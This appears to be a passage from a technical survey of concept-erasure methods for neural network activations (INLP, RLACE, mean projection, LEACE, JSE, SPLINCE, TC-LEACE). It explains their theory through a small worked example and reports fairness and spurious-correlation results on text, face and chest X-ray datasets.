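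The logistic loss that most probes use has no such formula, so the paper introduces an approximate method, RLACE. The average of two projections is not usually a projection, which makes the set of allowed matrices hard to search, so RLACE enlarges the set to include all such averages. It then alternates between a gradient step that improves the probe and a gradient step on P that makes the probe worse, moving P back to the nearest matrix in the enlarged set after each step on P.

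On GloVe, deleting a single direction with RLACE reduced the accuracy of linear gender classifiers to almost 50%, while INLP had not reached that level after 20 directions. This contradicted the 2020 paper's conclusion that dozens or hundreds of directions encode gender. The table compares the two methods on biographies, again with BERT activations. The researchers retrained the occupation classifier after each removal. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

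| Method | Directions deleted | Gender probe | Occupation accuracy | Gap in true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| RLACE | 1 | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| RLACE | 100 | 52.8% | 77.3% | 0.102 |

RLACE removed gender as thoroughly by deleting one direction as INLP did by deleting a hundred, and it lowered occupation accuracy by 0.3 points, compared with 7.2 for INLP. However, making an attribute unreadable to linear probes does not guarantee fairer predictions. In a BERT model fine-tuned on the occupation task, deleting one direction reduced the gender probe's accuracy from 96.9% to 54.6% but the gap only from 0.123 to 0.117.

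The RLACE experiments also used the raw pixels of small greyscale faces from CelebA, where the effect of a projection is visible. Deleting one direction for "glasses" made every face appear to have dark glasses, and a linear classifier could no longer tell who had worn glasses in the original photograph.

### Subtracting the difference between group means

Later in 2022, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed a method that needs neither repeated training nor a game. Mean projection takes the average activation vector of each group, μ₊ for red images and μ₋ for green ones, and deletes the direction

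w = μ₊ − μ₋

after rescaling it to length 1. The two groups then have the same average. An attribute with several values needs one direction fewer than it has values.

On GloVe, one mean projection reduced a linear gender classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, about the level that INLP reached after 14 rounds. It also disturbed the rest of the space less. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that mean projection changed 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words (three per word), while INLP changed 43. On the biographies, where they used a separate direction for each occupation, the two methods performed similarly. With BERT, mean projection gave slightly higher occupation accuracy (75.2% against 74.7%) but left a slightly larger gap (0.083 against 0.065).

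In the 2020 experiments, INLP raised the correlation between GloVe's word similarities and human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489. The gain came mostly from deleting directions in general rather than from removing gender. Most of it occurred after linear classifiers had nearly stopped detecting gender, and mean projection followed by 34 random projections gave an average correlation of 0.478.

### Why equal means stop linear probes

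Haghighatkhah and colleagues showed in experiments that mean projection works, and *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved why. *LEACE* defines an attribute as linearly guarded if no linear probe achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the probe's score, such as logistic loss or squared error. It proves that linear guardedness is equivalent to each of two simpler conditions, equal group means and zero covariance between h' and a.

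The last two conditions are equivalent because one is a multiple of the other. If p is the share of red images, and μ'₊ and μ'₋ are the means of h' for red and green images,

Cov(h', a) = 2p(1 − p)(μ'₊ − μ'₋)

As long as both colours occur, the left side is zero exactly when the means are equal.

Equal means imply guardedness by Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least as large as the loss at the group's average score. A linear probe's average score for a group is w·μ' + b, where μ' is the group's mean. If both groups have the same mean, they also have the same average score. A constant probe that outputs this score therefore does at least as well as the original probe.

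To prove the converse, we start from the best constant guess under logistic loss, where w is zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to w there is −Cov(h', a)/2. If the covariance is not zero, moving w a small step along the covariance gives a probe with lower loss than the constant guess, so guardedness requires zero covariance.

An affine eraser multiplies h by a matrix P and adds a constant, which changes the covariance from c to Pc. The proof therefore implies that the attribute is linearly guarded if and only if Pc = 0. For a binary attribute, c points in the same direction as the difference between the group means, so mean projection only needs to remove that one direction.

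### LEACE

Many matrices send c to zero, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least. With m as the mean of h, its formula for a binary attribute is

h' = h − c (cᵀS⁻¹(h − m)) / (cᵀS⁻¹c)

Linear regression on h gives cᵀS⁻¹(h − m) as the best linear estimate of a's deviation from its mean. LEACE then uses this estimate in a second regression to predict each activation's deviation from its own mean, and subtracts that prediction from the activation. The result has zero covariance with a, and its mean is still m.

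For the two-number layer, m is zero and the calculation is short:

S = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1] and c = (0.8, 1)

S⁻¹c = (0, 1), so cᵀS⁻¹h = a and cᵀS⁻¹c = 1

h' = (y, a) − (0.8, 1)a = (y − 0.8a, 0)

We can check the result by computing the mean of t = y − 0.8a for each color. Among red images, t is 0.2 in 90% of cases and −1.8 in the other 10%, so its mean is 0.18 − 0.18 = 0. Among green images, t is −0.2 in 90% of cases and 1.8 in the other 10%, so its mean is also 0.

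Among all affine maps that leave h' with zero covariance with a, LEACE minimises the mean squared distance between h' and h. The same formula is optimal even if the distance weights some directions more than others. The table compares the methods on the two-number layer. For this layer, mean projection gives the same result as the exact solution of the game for squared error.

| Method | h' | Directions deleted | Mean squared change | Logistic probe for colour |
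|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | (y, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 90% correct |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 2 | 2.00 | constant guess |
| Mean projection | (0.61t, −0.49t) | 1 | 1.78 | constant guess |
| LEACE | (t, 0) | 1 | 1.64 | constant guess |

Mean projection moves each point to the nearest place on the surface perpendicular to c, but h' does not have to lie on that surface, so another method can change the activations less. Belrose and colleagues give the example of a layer h = (u, u + a), where u is +1 or −1 at random, independently of a. Only the second number carries information about a, so mean projection deletes it and leaves (u, 0). LEACE uses the first number to restore part of the second, which gives (u, u) and halves the mean squared change from 2 to 1. If the activations are uncorrelated with each other and have equal variance, LEACE has nothing to restore and gives the same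 result as mean projection. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to steer generative models away from unwanted concepts, proved this for standardised activations.

LEACE also works for attributes with more than two values, removing at most k − 1 directions for an attribute with k values. The same formula applies to a continuous attribute such as a patient's age, but the guarantee then covers only probes trained on squared error. Researchers need to know the attribute to calculate c, but not to apply the finished formula to new inputs.

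### What the guarantee leaves out

Linear guardedness is a condition on loss, so a linear rule can still predict the attribute with high accuracy. In the two-number layer, t is positive for every image of class +1 and negative for every image of class −1. A rule that answers "red" whenever t is positive is therefore right 90% of the time, even after LEACE. Training on logistic loss does not find this rule, because the rare conflicting images lie far on the wrong side of the boundary and add a large loss. The average loss is lowest, at 0.693, when t has a weight of zero, and it rises to 0.734 when the weight is 1.

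This explains an apparent disagreement between the papers. Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn that mean projection can fail when a few outliers, such as the conflicting images in this example, pull a group's mean away from most of its members. Belrose and colleagues prove that it always works, but they measure convex loss, while Haghighatkhah and colleagues count wrong answers. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also propose a version based on a multidimensional median that guarantees a minimum number of wrong answers, but it takes too long to compute in layers with hundreds of dimensions.

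The 90% rule provides no more information about colour than the digit's class does, but within one class the value of t identifies the colour exactly (in class +1, t is 0.2 for red and 1.8 for green).

### Which layer to edit

The guarantee is most useful just before a linear classifier. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained the whole network, froze it, and edited only the last hidden layer, so that the classifier received only edited activations. The edit adds no computation at run time, because the affine map and the linear layer after it can be combined into a single linear layer.

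After an edit to an earlier layer, the network can partly rebuild the attribute. No later layer can recover information that h' has lost entirely, but linear erasure may only stop linear probes from detecting it. In the two-number layer, t takes four values, each corresponding to a single colour, so one nonlinear layer is enough to recover the colour from t. The attribute can also bypass the edit through a residual connection or, in a language model, through the activations of other words.

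To test how much the choice of layer matters, Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time and measured how well the model still predicted words. LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, although other researchers had found that probes predicted parts of speech best from earlier layers. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, but it deleted 360 dimensions while LEACE deleted only 17, so the INLP result may reflect damage to other information.

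Belrose and colleagues erased the attribute from every layer to keep later layers from rebuilding it in linear form, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They worked through the layers in order, fitting LEACE to each layer's activations and applying it before passing the edited activations to the next layer. Fitting all the erasers to the unedited network would be faster but might fail, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive.

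They scrubbed part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models and measured the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text, where lower is better. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, LEACE raised this number from 0.69 to 1.73, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An orthogonal method closely related to mean projection raised it to 3.24, so LEACE's smaller edits did less damage. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, LEACE raised it from 0.62 to 3.20. A model that uses only the frequency of each word or word fragment needs 2.66 bits, so the scrubbing had probably damaged much more than grammar.

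Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE can make a vector longer, and when it was applied repeatedly in some models, the activations grew until the calculation failed. Belrose and colleagues solved this by blending the LEACE matrix with an orthogonal projection whenever the total variance would otherwise increase. The blend still maps c to zero because both matrices do.

### Whether to refit the classifier

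A classifier trained on h may do badly on h'. Suppose the classifier for the two-number layer used only colour, with weights (0, 1). After LEACE, it gives every image a score of zero. After mean projection, its score is −0.49t, which has the wrong sign for every image. A classifier retrained on either version of h' could use t to identify the digit's class every time. In a real layer, however, noise could easily make it hard to distinguish the values 0.2 and −0.2, which together cover 90% of the images.

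The choice between LEACE and mean projection often has no effect on predictions after retraining. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved that if two projections delete the same directions, a linear classifier retrained on either set of edited activations makes the same predictions, because a linear map converts one set into the other. The theorem requires a loss with a unique minimum and no penalty on large weights. With a penalty, or with a frozen classifier, the predictions usually differ. A small edit is therefore most useful when the later layers are not retrained, as in amnesic probing.

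Retraining can also bring the bias back. On the biographies, Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's last layer, which reduced occupation accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the gap in true positive rate between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the occupation classifier raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. This shows that Ravfogel and colleagues made too strong a claim in 2020 when they argued that a classifier trained only on guarded activations cannot take gender into account. One likely reason is that men and women can have the same mean activation over the whole dataset but different means among nurses or surgeons. The 2020 experiments on biographies partly allowed for this by training each INLP classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation.

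Anyone who refits the classifier should therefore measure bias again afterwards, on data that include bias-conflicting examples.

### Testing the erasure on new data

A probe that checks an erasure must be trained on h', and it needs data that was not used to fit the erasure. LEACE calculates c, S and m from a sample and makes the group means exactly equal in that sample. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a logistic probe trained and tested on the same sample must then score an AUROC of exactly 0.5. This score confirms that the arithmetic is correct but gives no evidence about other inputs. In a new sample, the means will differ slightly from the estimates, so some linear information will remain.

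They measured how much remains by applying LEACE to activations from four pretrained image networks for 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, and averaged each network's results over the pairs.

| Probe after LEACE | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.5 exactly |
| Linear, new data | 0.538–0.554 |
| Nonlinear, new data | 0.863–0.903 |

On new data, linear probes predicted the attribute only slightly better than chance, so the erasure largely worked as intended. The nonlinear probes could still recover much of the information about the attribute.

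The amount of linear information that remains depends on the number of dimensions d and the number of examples n used to fit the eraser. He and colleagues show that, when the attribute is strongly encoded, the squared difference left between the group means is proportional to d/n, after rescaling the activations to equal variance. Their CelebA networks output 768 numbers per image, and they fitted each eraser to roughly 93,000 images. Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images, and ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 numbers per image, so d/n would be about fifty times as large. An eraser fitted to Waterbirds could therefore leave considerably more linear information about the background in new images.

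A sound test therefore uses three separate sets of data, one to fit the eraser, one to train the probe and one to test the probe. He and colleagues also kept all photographs of one person, and all X-rays of one patient, in the same set. Otherwise, a probe could score well by recognising people from its training data.

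## Removing an attribute that is correlated with the label

A spurious attribute is, by definition, correlated with the label in the training data. This makes it harder to erase than an unrelated attribute, because some of the information that reveals the attribute also reveals the label. *MANCE* (2026), a study of concept erasure, tests how erasing one attribute affects others, using the 40 attributes in CelebA. After erasing an attribute, such as sex, it measures how well the layer still encodes the five attributes least correlated with it and the five most correlated. Preserving the most correlated attributes is the stricter test, because they are partial proxies for the erased attribute.

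The source of the conflict is visible in the covariance c = Cov(h, a), which mean projection and LEACE remove. It is the sum of two parts:

c = (covariance of h and a within a class, averaged over the classes) + (covariance between the class means of h and of a)

For the two-number layer h = (y, a) from the previous section, the within-class part is (0, 0.36) and the part due to the class means is (0.8, 0.64). The within-class part is information about colour that the class does not provide. The class-mean part exists only because class and colour are correlated, and its larger component is along the class coordinate.

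### How INLP can damage a clean layer

INLP deletes the directions that its probes use, and a maximum-margin probe for colour may give weight to shape even when colour alone would separate the data perfectly. Kumar and colleagues proved what follows for INLP when the layer consists of two separate parts, one with the label's features and one with the attribute's:

- If the first probe gives weight to both parts, the projection mixes them. Each part of h' then depends on both the label's and the attribute's features, and later projections cannot undo this.
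- If the first probe gives weight only to the label's features, the projection damages those and leaves the attribute's features intact.
- Each further projection shortens the activation vectors, provided that the new probe uses a new direction along which they still extend. Enough rounds can therefore reduce every vector to zero.

The layer used earlier to illustrate tilted probes shows the mixing. Its maximum-margin probe for colour has weights (0.5, 0.5). If s and k are an image's shape and colour coordinates, deleting this direction gives

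h' = ((s − k)/2, (k − s)/2)

| Image | Share of training images | h | h' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class +1, red (matching) | 45% | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Class −1, green (matching) | 45% | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Class +1, green (conflicting) | 5% | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
| Class −1, red (conflicting) | 5% | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |

The projection maps the colour-matching images of both classes to the same point. A classifier that used only shape was right about every image before the projection, but now gives 90% of them a score of zero. Retraining cannot raise accuracy above 55%, because the best possible classifier gets the conflicting images right and assigns all the others to one class.

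The projection has not even removed colour, since the conflicting images still reveal it. INLP therefore runs a second round and deletes the only remaining direction, which maps every image to (0, 0).

The first projection can also make a shape-only classifier depend on colour. Suppose a digit of class +1 is unusually red, at (1, 2). The projection changes its shape coordinate from 1 to −0.5, so the classifier misclassifies it. A less red digit of the same class, at (1, 0.5), gets a shape coordinate of 0.25 and is classified correctly.

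### Tests on classifiers that ignore the attribute

The theorem assumes the maximum margin and neatly separated features, neither of which is guaranteed in a real network. Kumar and colleagues therefore tested INLP on four text datasets without these assumptions. They trained each classifier only on examples with one value of the attribute, so the attribute could not help it predict the label. They then froze the classifier and fitted INLP to other data, varying the share of examples in which label and attribute agreed from 50% (no correlation) upwards. An ideal removal method would leave the accuracy of these classifiers unchanged.

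| Dataset | Label | Attribute | Accuracy of the clean classifier after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | contains a number word | sentence length | 50%, with or without a correlation |
| MultiNLI | second sentence contradicts the first | negation words | chance, unless uncorrelated |
| Twitter-PAN16 | tweet mentions another user | author's gender | below 60%, unless uncorrelated |
| Twitter-AAE | sentiment | author's race | below 60%, unless uncorrelated |

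On the synthetic sentences, a stronger correlation made accuracy fall after fewer rounds of INLP. Stopping as soon as the classifier's accuracy starts to drop can be worse than not using INLP at all. When label and attribute agreed in 80% of the synthetic sentences, accuracy dropped at the seventh round. By then, changing a sentence's length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it did before INLP.

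The experiments also count against amnesic probing with INLP. In that test, a drop in accuracy is evidence that the network used the attribute, but here accuracy dropped for classifiers that did not use it.

Changing only the attribute is difficult in real text, so Kumar and colleagues measured reliance there with their spuriousness score, which here compares a task classifier's accuracy on bias-conflicting examples with a clean classifier's. A clean classifier scores 0, and a colour-only classifier in the running example scores 1. On the synthetic sentences, the score correlated at 0.83 with the effect of changing the sentence length. However, the score can mislead after a destructive removal. A classifier that guesses at random because its layer is empty gets about half of the conflicting examples right, so it scores 0.5 against a perfect clean classifier even though it uses no attribute.

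### Estimating both sets of directions together

One response is to tell the method which directions belong to the label. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, assume that the directions for the label and those for the attribute are perpendicular. Their method, JSE, works as follows:

1. Fit two logistic regressions to the activations together, one for y and one for a, and require their weight vectors to be perpendicular.
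2. Delete the label direction from a working copy of the activations and fit both regressions again. Repeat until no further label direction passes the tests in step 3, with the roles of label and attribute swapped.
3. Test the attribute direction from the last fit. It must predict the attribute better than a constant guess does, and it must predict the attribute better than it predicts the label.
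4. If it passes, delete it from the original activations and return to step 1. Otherwise, stop.

In the layer with the tilted probe, requiring the colour and label weights to be perpendicular prevents the tilt. Turning the colour weights towards shape by a small angle θ still increases the colour margin, but the label weights must turn too, which reduces the label margin from 1 to cos θ − sin θ. With weight vectors of equal length, the smaller of the two margins is largest when θ is zero. JSE would therefore delete only the colour coordinate. The remaining shape coordinate predicts colour with 90% accuracy but the label with 100%, so it fails the test in step 3 and JSE would keep it, whereas INLP would delete it.

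JSE therefore does not produce linear guardedness in this example, because a probe can still guess the colour from the class. It removes only the information about colour that lies in directions separate from those that encode the class.

Holstege and colleagues tested JSE on the last hidden layer of fine-tuned networks, after compressing the activations to 300 dimensions for images and 100 for text. For MultiNLI, the attribute was a pair of exclamation marks they added to the second sentence. After removing the attribute, they refitted the linear classifier and tested it on data without the spurious correlation. The table gives worst-group accuracy when attribute and label agreed in 90% of the training examples, averaged over five runs.

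| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 72.4% | 55.3% | 49.7% |
| INLP | 71.8% | 57.4% | 48.1% |
| RLACE | 57.4% | 57.2% | 61.2% |
| LEACE | 61.1% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| JSE | 87.8% | 74.4% | 63.4% |

On the two image datasets, JSE did far better than the other methods. On Waterbirds, its score stayed close to the roughly 87.5% that every method reached when background and bird were unrelated in training. A strong correlation still lowered its worst-group accuracy on CelebA, which was 80.9% with no correlation in training and fell steadily from 81.8% to 74.4% as agreement between attribute and label rose from 60% to 90%. LEACE did better than JSE on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had made the two sets of features overlap in BERT, which would violate the assumption that their directions are perpendicular.

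LEACE lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by reversing the bias. Without LEACE, accuracy was 98.4% and 92.0% in the two groups whose background matched the bird, and 77.5% and 72.9% in the two conflicting groups. With LEACE, it was 61.1% and 78.6% in the matching groups, and 91.1% and 95.4% in the conflicting ones. Holstege and colleagues attribute this to the mixing that Kumar and colleagues described, but a reversal can also happen without mixing. In the two-number layer, where class and colour start out perfectly separate, LEACE leaves the matching images much closer to the boundary than the conflicting ones, so a little noise would make accuracy lower on the matching images.

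Holstege and colleagues also ran the test with BERT trained only on sentence pairs without the exclamation marks. Applying JSE did not reduce its accuracy, while the other methods reduced it more as the correlation grew stronger.

### Preserving the covariance with the label

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters took a different approach with SPLINCE, called SPLICE in one version of the paper. It keeps linear guardedness but adds a second constraint:

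Cov(h', a) = 0

Cov(h', y) = Cov(h, y)

SPLINCE is the affine map that satisfies both constraints while changing the activations least. The constraints are compatible unless Cov(h, y) and Cov(h, a) are parallel, in which case removing one removes the other.

In the two-number layer, Cov(h, y) is (1, 0.8) and SPLINCE gives

h' = (2.78t, 2.22t), where t = y − 0.8a

Matching images now lie at ±(0.56, 0.44) and conflicting images at ±(5, 4). SPLINCE restores the covariance with the label by stretching what remains after LEACE, which raises the mean squared change from 1.64 to 4.56. The conflicting images are still nine times as far from the boundary as the matching ones.

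Stretching does not affect a linear classifier refitted without a penalty on large weights. For a binary attribute, LEACE, mean projection and SPLINCE all delete only the direction of c, so the previous section's theorem on projections that delete the same directions applies. In the two-number layer, all three output multiples of t, and refitting cancels the difference in scale.

The choice of method still matters when the later layers stay frozen, or when training penalises large weights, because stronger signals need smaller weights. The frozen colour-only classifier that failed after LEACE and mean projection gives a score of 2.22t after SPLINCE, which has the right sign for every image. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters report that SPLINCE outperformed earlier methods on *Bias in Bios* and on Winobias, a test of gender stereotypes in language models. Their theorem implies that any advantage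 over LEACE on a binary attribute must come from a penalty, frozen layers or some other departure from the theorem's conditions.

### Guardedness overall or within each class

He and colleagues proved that the problem comes from the goal of these methods, not from how they are built. They distinguish global guardedness, in which red and green images have the same mean activations overall, from guardedness within each class, in which red and green images of the same class have the same mean activations. If the label and attribute are correlated, a layer cannot have both properties and still allow a linear score that has a different average for each class.

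The proof is short. Suppose that a linear score of h' has mean g₊ for images of class +1, whatever their colour, and g₋ for images of class −1. In the running example, 90% of red images and 10% of green images belong to class +1, so

mean score for red images = 0.9g₊ + 0.1g₋

mean score for green images = 0.1g₊ + 0.9g₋

difference = 0.8(g₊ − g₋)

Global guardedness requires the difference to be zero. Then g₊ equals g₋, and the score does not distinguish the classes on average. For other data, the factor of 0.8 becomes

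β = P(y = +1 | a = +1) − P(y = +1 | a = −1)

and the argument works whenever β is not zero.

A useful score on a globally guarded layer must therefore differ between the colours within at least one class. In the two-number layer after LEACE, for example, t within class +1 is 0.2 for red images and 1.8 for green ones. SPLINCE also always leaves some linear information about the attribute within at least one class, because it preserves the covariance with the label.

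The theorem also explains why many methods fail the test with a clean classifier. Such a classifier gives red and green images of one class the same average score, and global guardedness rules this out. An eraser that achieves global guardedness on correlated data must therefore change the classifier's scores. JSE could pass the test because it is not designed to achieve guardedness. Fitting the eraser to balanced data would also avoid the conflict, because β is then zero, but the size of the rarest group limits the amount of balanced data.

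He and colleagues derived how much a linear classifier loses. They compare pairs of inputs from opposite classes and assume that scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every group. If the classes are equally well separated within each colour, with a distance of Δ standard deviations between their means, then after global erasure

AUROC for matching pairs = Φ((1 − β)Δ/√2)

AUROC for conflicting pairs = Φ((1 + β)Δ/√2)

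where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A matching pair here consists of a red image of class +1 and a green one of class −1, and a conflicting pair has the colours reversed. With β = 0.8 and an AUROC of 0.95 within each colour, the formula gives 0.63 for matching pairs and more than 0.99 for conflicting ones. This is the same reversal of the bias as on Waterbirds, and matching pairs are far more common.

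### Conditional leakage

The same paper distinguishes two ways of inferring an attribute from activations. The first is imputation, guessing the attribute from the label. In the running example, guessing the colour from the digit's class gives an AUROC of 0.9, and in general the AUROC is 1/2 + |β|/2. The second is conditional leakage, which He and colleagues measure by comparing only inputs of the same class, where the label doesn't help.

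A probe applied to all classes together can miss information about the attribute that is available within a class, even when the attribute and the label are uncorrelated. In an extreme case, a layer outputs only the exclusive-or of two independent random bits, the label and the attribute. The output alone reveals nothing about the attribute, but anyone who also knows the label can work out the attribute exactly. LEACE can also leave linear information about the attribute within a class at β = 0. This happens whenever the covariances of h and a within the two classes are non-zero and point along different lines, because LEACE deletes only one direction.

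Their alternative, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), applies the LEACE formula to the within-class covariances c₊ and c₋ instead of the overall covariance c. It deletes at most two directions, one per class, and leaves alone the part of c that comes from the class means. Fitting it requires the label and the attribute for every example, but it produces a single affine map that can be applied to new inputs without either.

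In the two-number layer, c₊ and c₋ are both (0, 0.36), and TC-LEACE gives

h' = (y, 0.8y)

Replacing each image's colour with the average colour of its class removes conditional leakage, because all images of a class then have the same colour. The original colour can still be guessed from the class with 90% accuracy, so overall linear guardedness is lost, as the theorem requires. Removing conditional leakage is arguably the better goal for spurious attributes, because a linear classifier then gives red and green digits of the same class the same average score.

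### X-rays and faces

He and colleagues tested TC-LEACE on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The label was a collapsed lung and the attribute was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. About 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without showed a collapsed lung, so β was about 0.77. They were concerned about privacy, since a hospital that shares activations for diagnosis may not want to reveal past treatment. Chest tubes are also a well-known shortcut, because a network can detect the treatment instead of the disease.

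The activations came from RAD-DINO, the medical network in the audit described earlier. All figures are AUROCs on new patients. To detect the tube, He and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear probes and used whichever did better on validation data, except in the row for linear probes alone.

| Prediction | No removal | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
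| Collapsed lung, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

TC-LEACE avoided 76% of the loss that LEACE caused in the linear classifier, with about the same conditional leakage. Comparing patients with the same diagnosis shows that LEACE left a lot of information about the tube. An audit of all patients together would have suggested that none remained beyond the diagnosis itself, because probes predicted the tube less well after LEACE than the diagnosis alone would have (0.804 against 0.886). It would also have made TC-LEACE look worse than LEACE, because the overall figure includes what the diagnosis reveals about the tube.

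LEACE reversed the bias here too. Before removal, the linear classifier's AUROC against healthy, untubed lungs was 0.063 higher for treated lungs than for untreated ones. After LEACE it was 0.194 lower for treated lungs, and after TC-LEACE it was 0.033 higher. The classifier also did better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE on images without any tube (0.854 against 0.808), so TC-LEACE's advantage did not come merely from keeping the shortcut.

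Estimation error caused some of the linear leakage that remained after both methods. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers to the test images, a linear probe's AUROC after TC-LEACE was 0.502 in one diagnosis group and 0.483 in the other, both close to chance. After LEACE it was still 0.564 and 0.530, and more data would not remove this leakage.

They also tested a published defence that subtracts the average difference between patients with and without a tube from each tubed patient's activations. It increased conditional leakage, measured with nonlinear probes, by 0.066 to 0.142 AUROC over the original activations. The cause may be the same as in the two-number layer, where subtracting the overall colour difference changes the class coordinate from y, which doesn't depend on colour within a class, to y − 0.8a, which does.

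CelebA provided a wider range of correlations. In each of the 85 attribute pairs described earlier, one attribute was the label and the other was erased, with |β| between 0 and 0.684. LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original conditional leakage in the four networks, most of it detectable only by nonlinear probes. For linear classifiers, the formula for the loss from global erasure used only measurements made before erasure. It predicted the loss on pairs of images with different attribute values with an average error of about 0.003 AUROC. On the X-rays, it predicted a loss of 0.146, and the actual loss was 0.128.

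TC-LEACE had a larger advantage when the correlation was stronger. For the third of pairs with the strongest correlations, it avoided about two thirds of this loss. For the third with the weakest, where LEACE has little label information to destroy, TC-LEACE was very slightly worse, probably because it can delete two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Conditional leakage was slightly lower than with LEACE.

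TC-LEACE depends on bias-conflicting examples, which become scarcer as the correlation gets stronger. Only 170 of the X-rays show a tube without a collapsed lung, and each eraser was fitted to about 100 of them, in a layer with 768 dimensions. Among patients without a collapsed lung, a linear probe for the tube did slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE (0.651 against 0.608). The Waterbirds dataset would be harder still, with only 56 waterbirds on land.

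### Separating label and attribute before erasure

Another option is to rearrange the activations first, so that erasing the attribute does less harm to the label. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure the harm as interference:

interference = 1 − (how well a probe predicts y after LEACE removes a) / (how well it predicts y before)

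A probe's score here is its improvement over a constant guess. If the score is measured as the share of variance explained by linear regression, the interference in the two-number layer is 0.64, because regression explains all the variance in y before LEACE and 36% afterwards. Pont and Garth train a transformation of the activations that lowers the interference while keeping the label and the attribute predictable, and then apply an ordinary eraser.

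The tests used activations compressed to 128 dimensions, taken from pretrained networks that had not been fine-tuned for the task. The table shows worst-group accuracy after erasure that left little linear information about the attribute, which required a leakage score below 10%. On Waterbirds, the score was 80% before removal.

| Dataset | No removal | LEACE | SPLINCE | Separation, then LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
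| Waterbirds | 56.5% | 13.7% | 13.7% | 74.5% |
| *Bias in Bios* | 78.8% | 59.5% | 59.0% | 81.6% |
| Tweets (DIAL) | 39.2% | 50.5% | 50.5% | 58.0% |
| Online comments (Jigsaw) | 53.3% | 52.6% | 52.6% | 60.6% |

LEACE and SPLINCE gave the same result on three datasets and nearly the same on the fourth, as expected for refitted linear classifiers. Both badly hurt the result on Waterbirds but improved it on the tweets, so erasing a correlated attribute is not always harmful. Pont and Garth tried seven erasers, and separation improved the result of each one on every dataset, by an average of 21.9 points.

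The gains are consistent with the theorem by He and colleagues. When the label and attribute have a correlation of 0.8, a linear score on a perfectly guarded layer can explain at most 36% of the variance in the label, no matter how the activations were transformed beforehand. Accuracy can still be high, because it depends only on the sign of the score. In the two-number layer, for example, a transformation that reduced the noise around 0.2 and −0.2 would make the matching images easier to classify without moving their averages. The red and green images of at least one class would still have different averages, so low overall leakage in these experiments is not evidence of low leakage within a class.

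## Erasure that holds against nonlinear probes

A layer can reveal an attribute exactly even when it is linearly guarded, meaning that no linear probe achieves a lower average loss than a constant guess. Suppose a layer outputs a single number, h, which is −1 for half of the red images, +1 for the other half, and 0 for every green image. Both groups have a mean of zero, so LEACE and mean projection leave the layer unchanged. But |h| is 1 for every red image and 0 for every green one, so a probe with two hidden units can separate the colours perfectly by computing |h|.

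To stop every possible probe, h' must have the same distribution for both colours. Matching the means and variances would not be enough. If three quarters of the green images lay at 0 and an eighth at each of −2 and +2, both groups would have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but |h| would still give the colour.

Real layers behave much like this example. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, trained small neural networks as probes before and after applying LEACE. They used tweets from the DIAL dataset, in which the label is sentiment and the attribute is dialect (African-American or Standard American English), a stand-in for race.

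| Activations | Attribute | Constant guess | Probe before LEACE | Probe after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe words | gender | 50.0% | 100.0% | 96.3% |
| *Bias in Bios*, BERT | gender | 53.5% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| DIAL tweets | race | 50.0% | 88.0% | 84.5% |

### When linear erasure is enough

Linear erasure does not stop later nonlinear layers from using the attribute, because they can compute |h| just as a probe can. If only a linear classifier follows the edited layer, its average score is the same for both colours, but it may still give an answer more often for one colour than for the other. In the one-number layer, a classifier that answers +1 whenever h exceeds 0.5 does so for half of the red images and none of the green ones.

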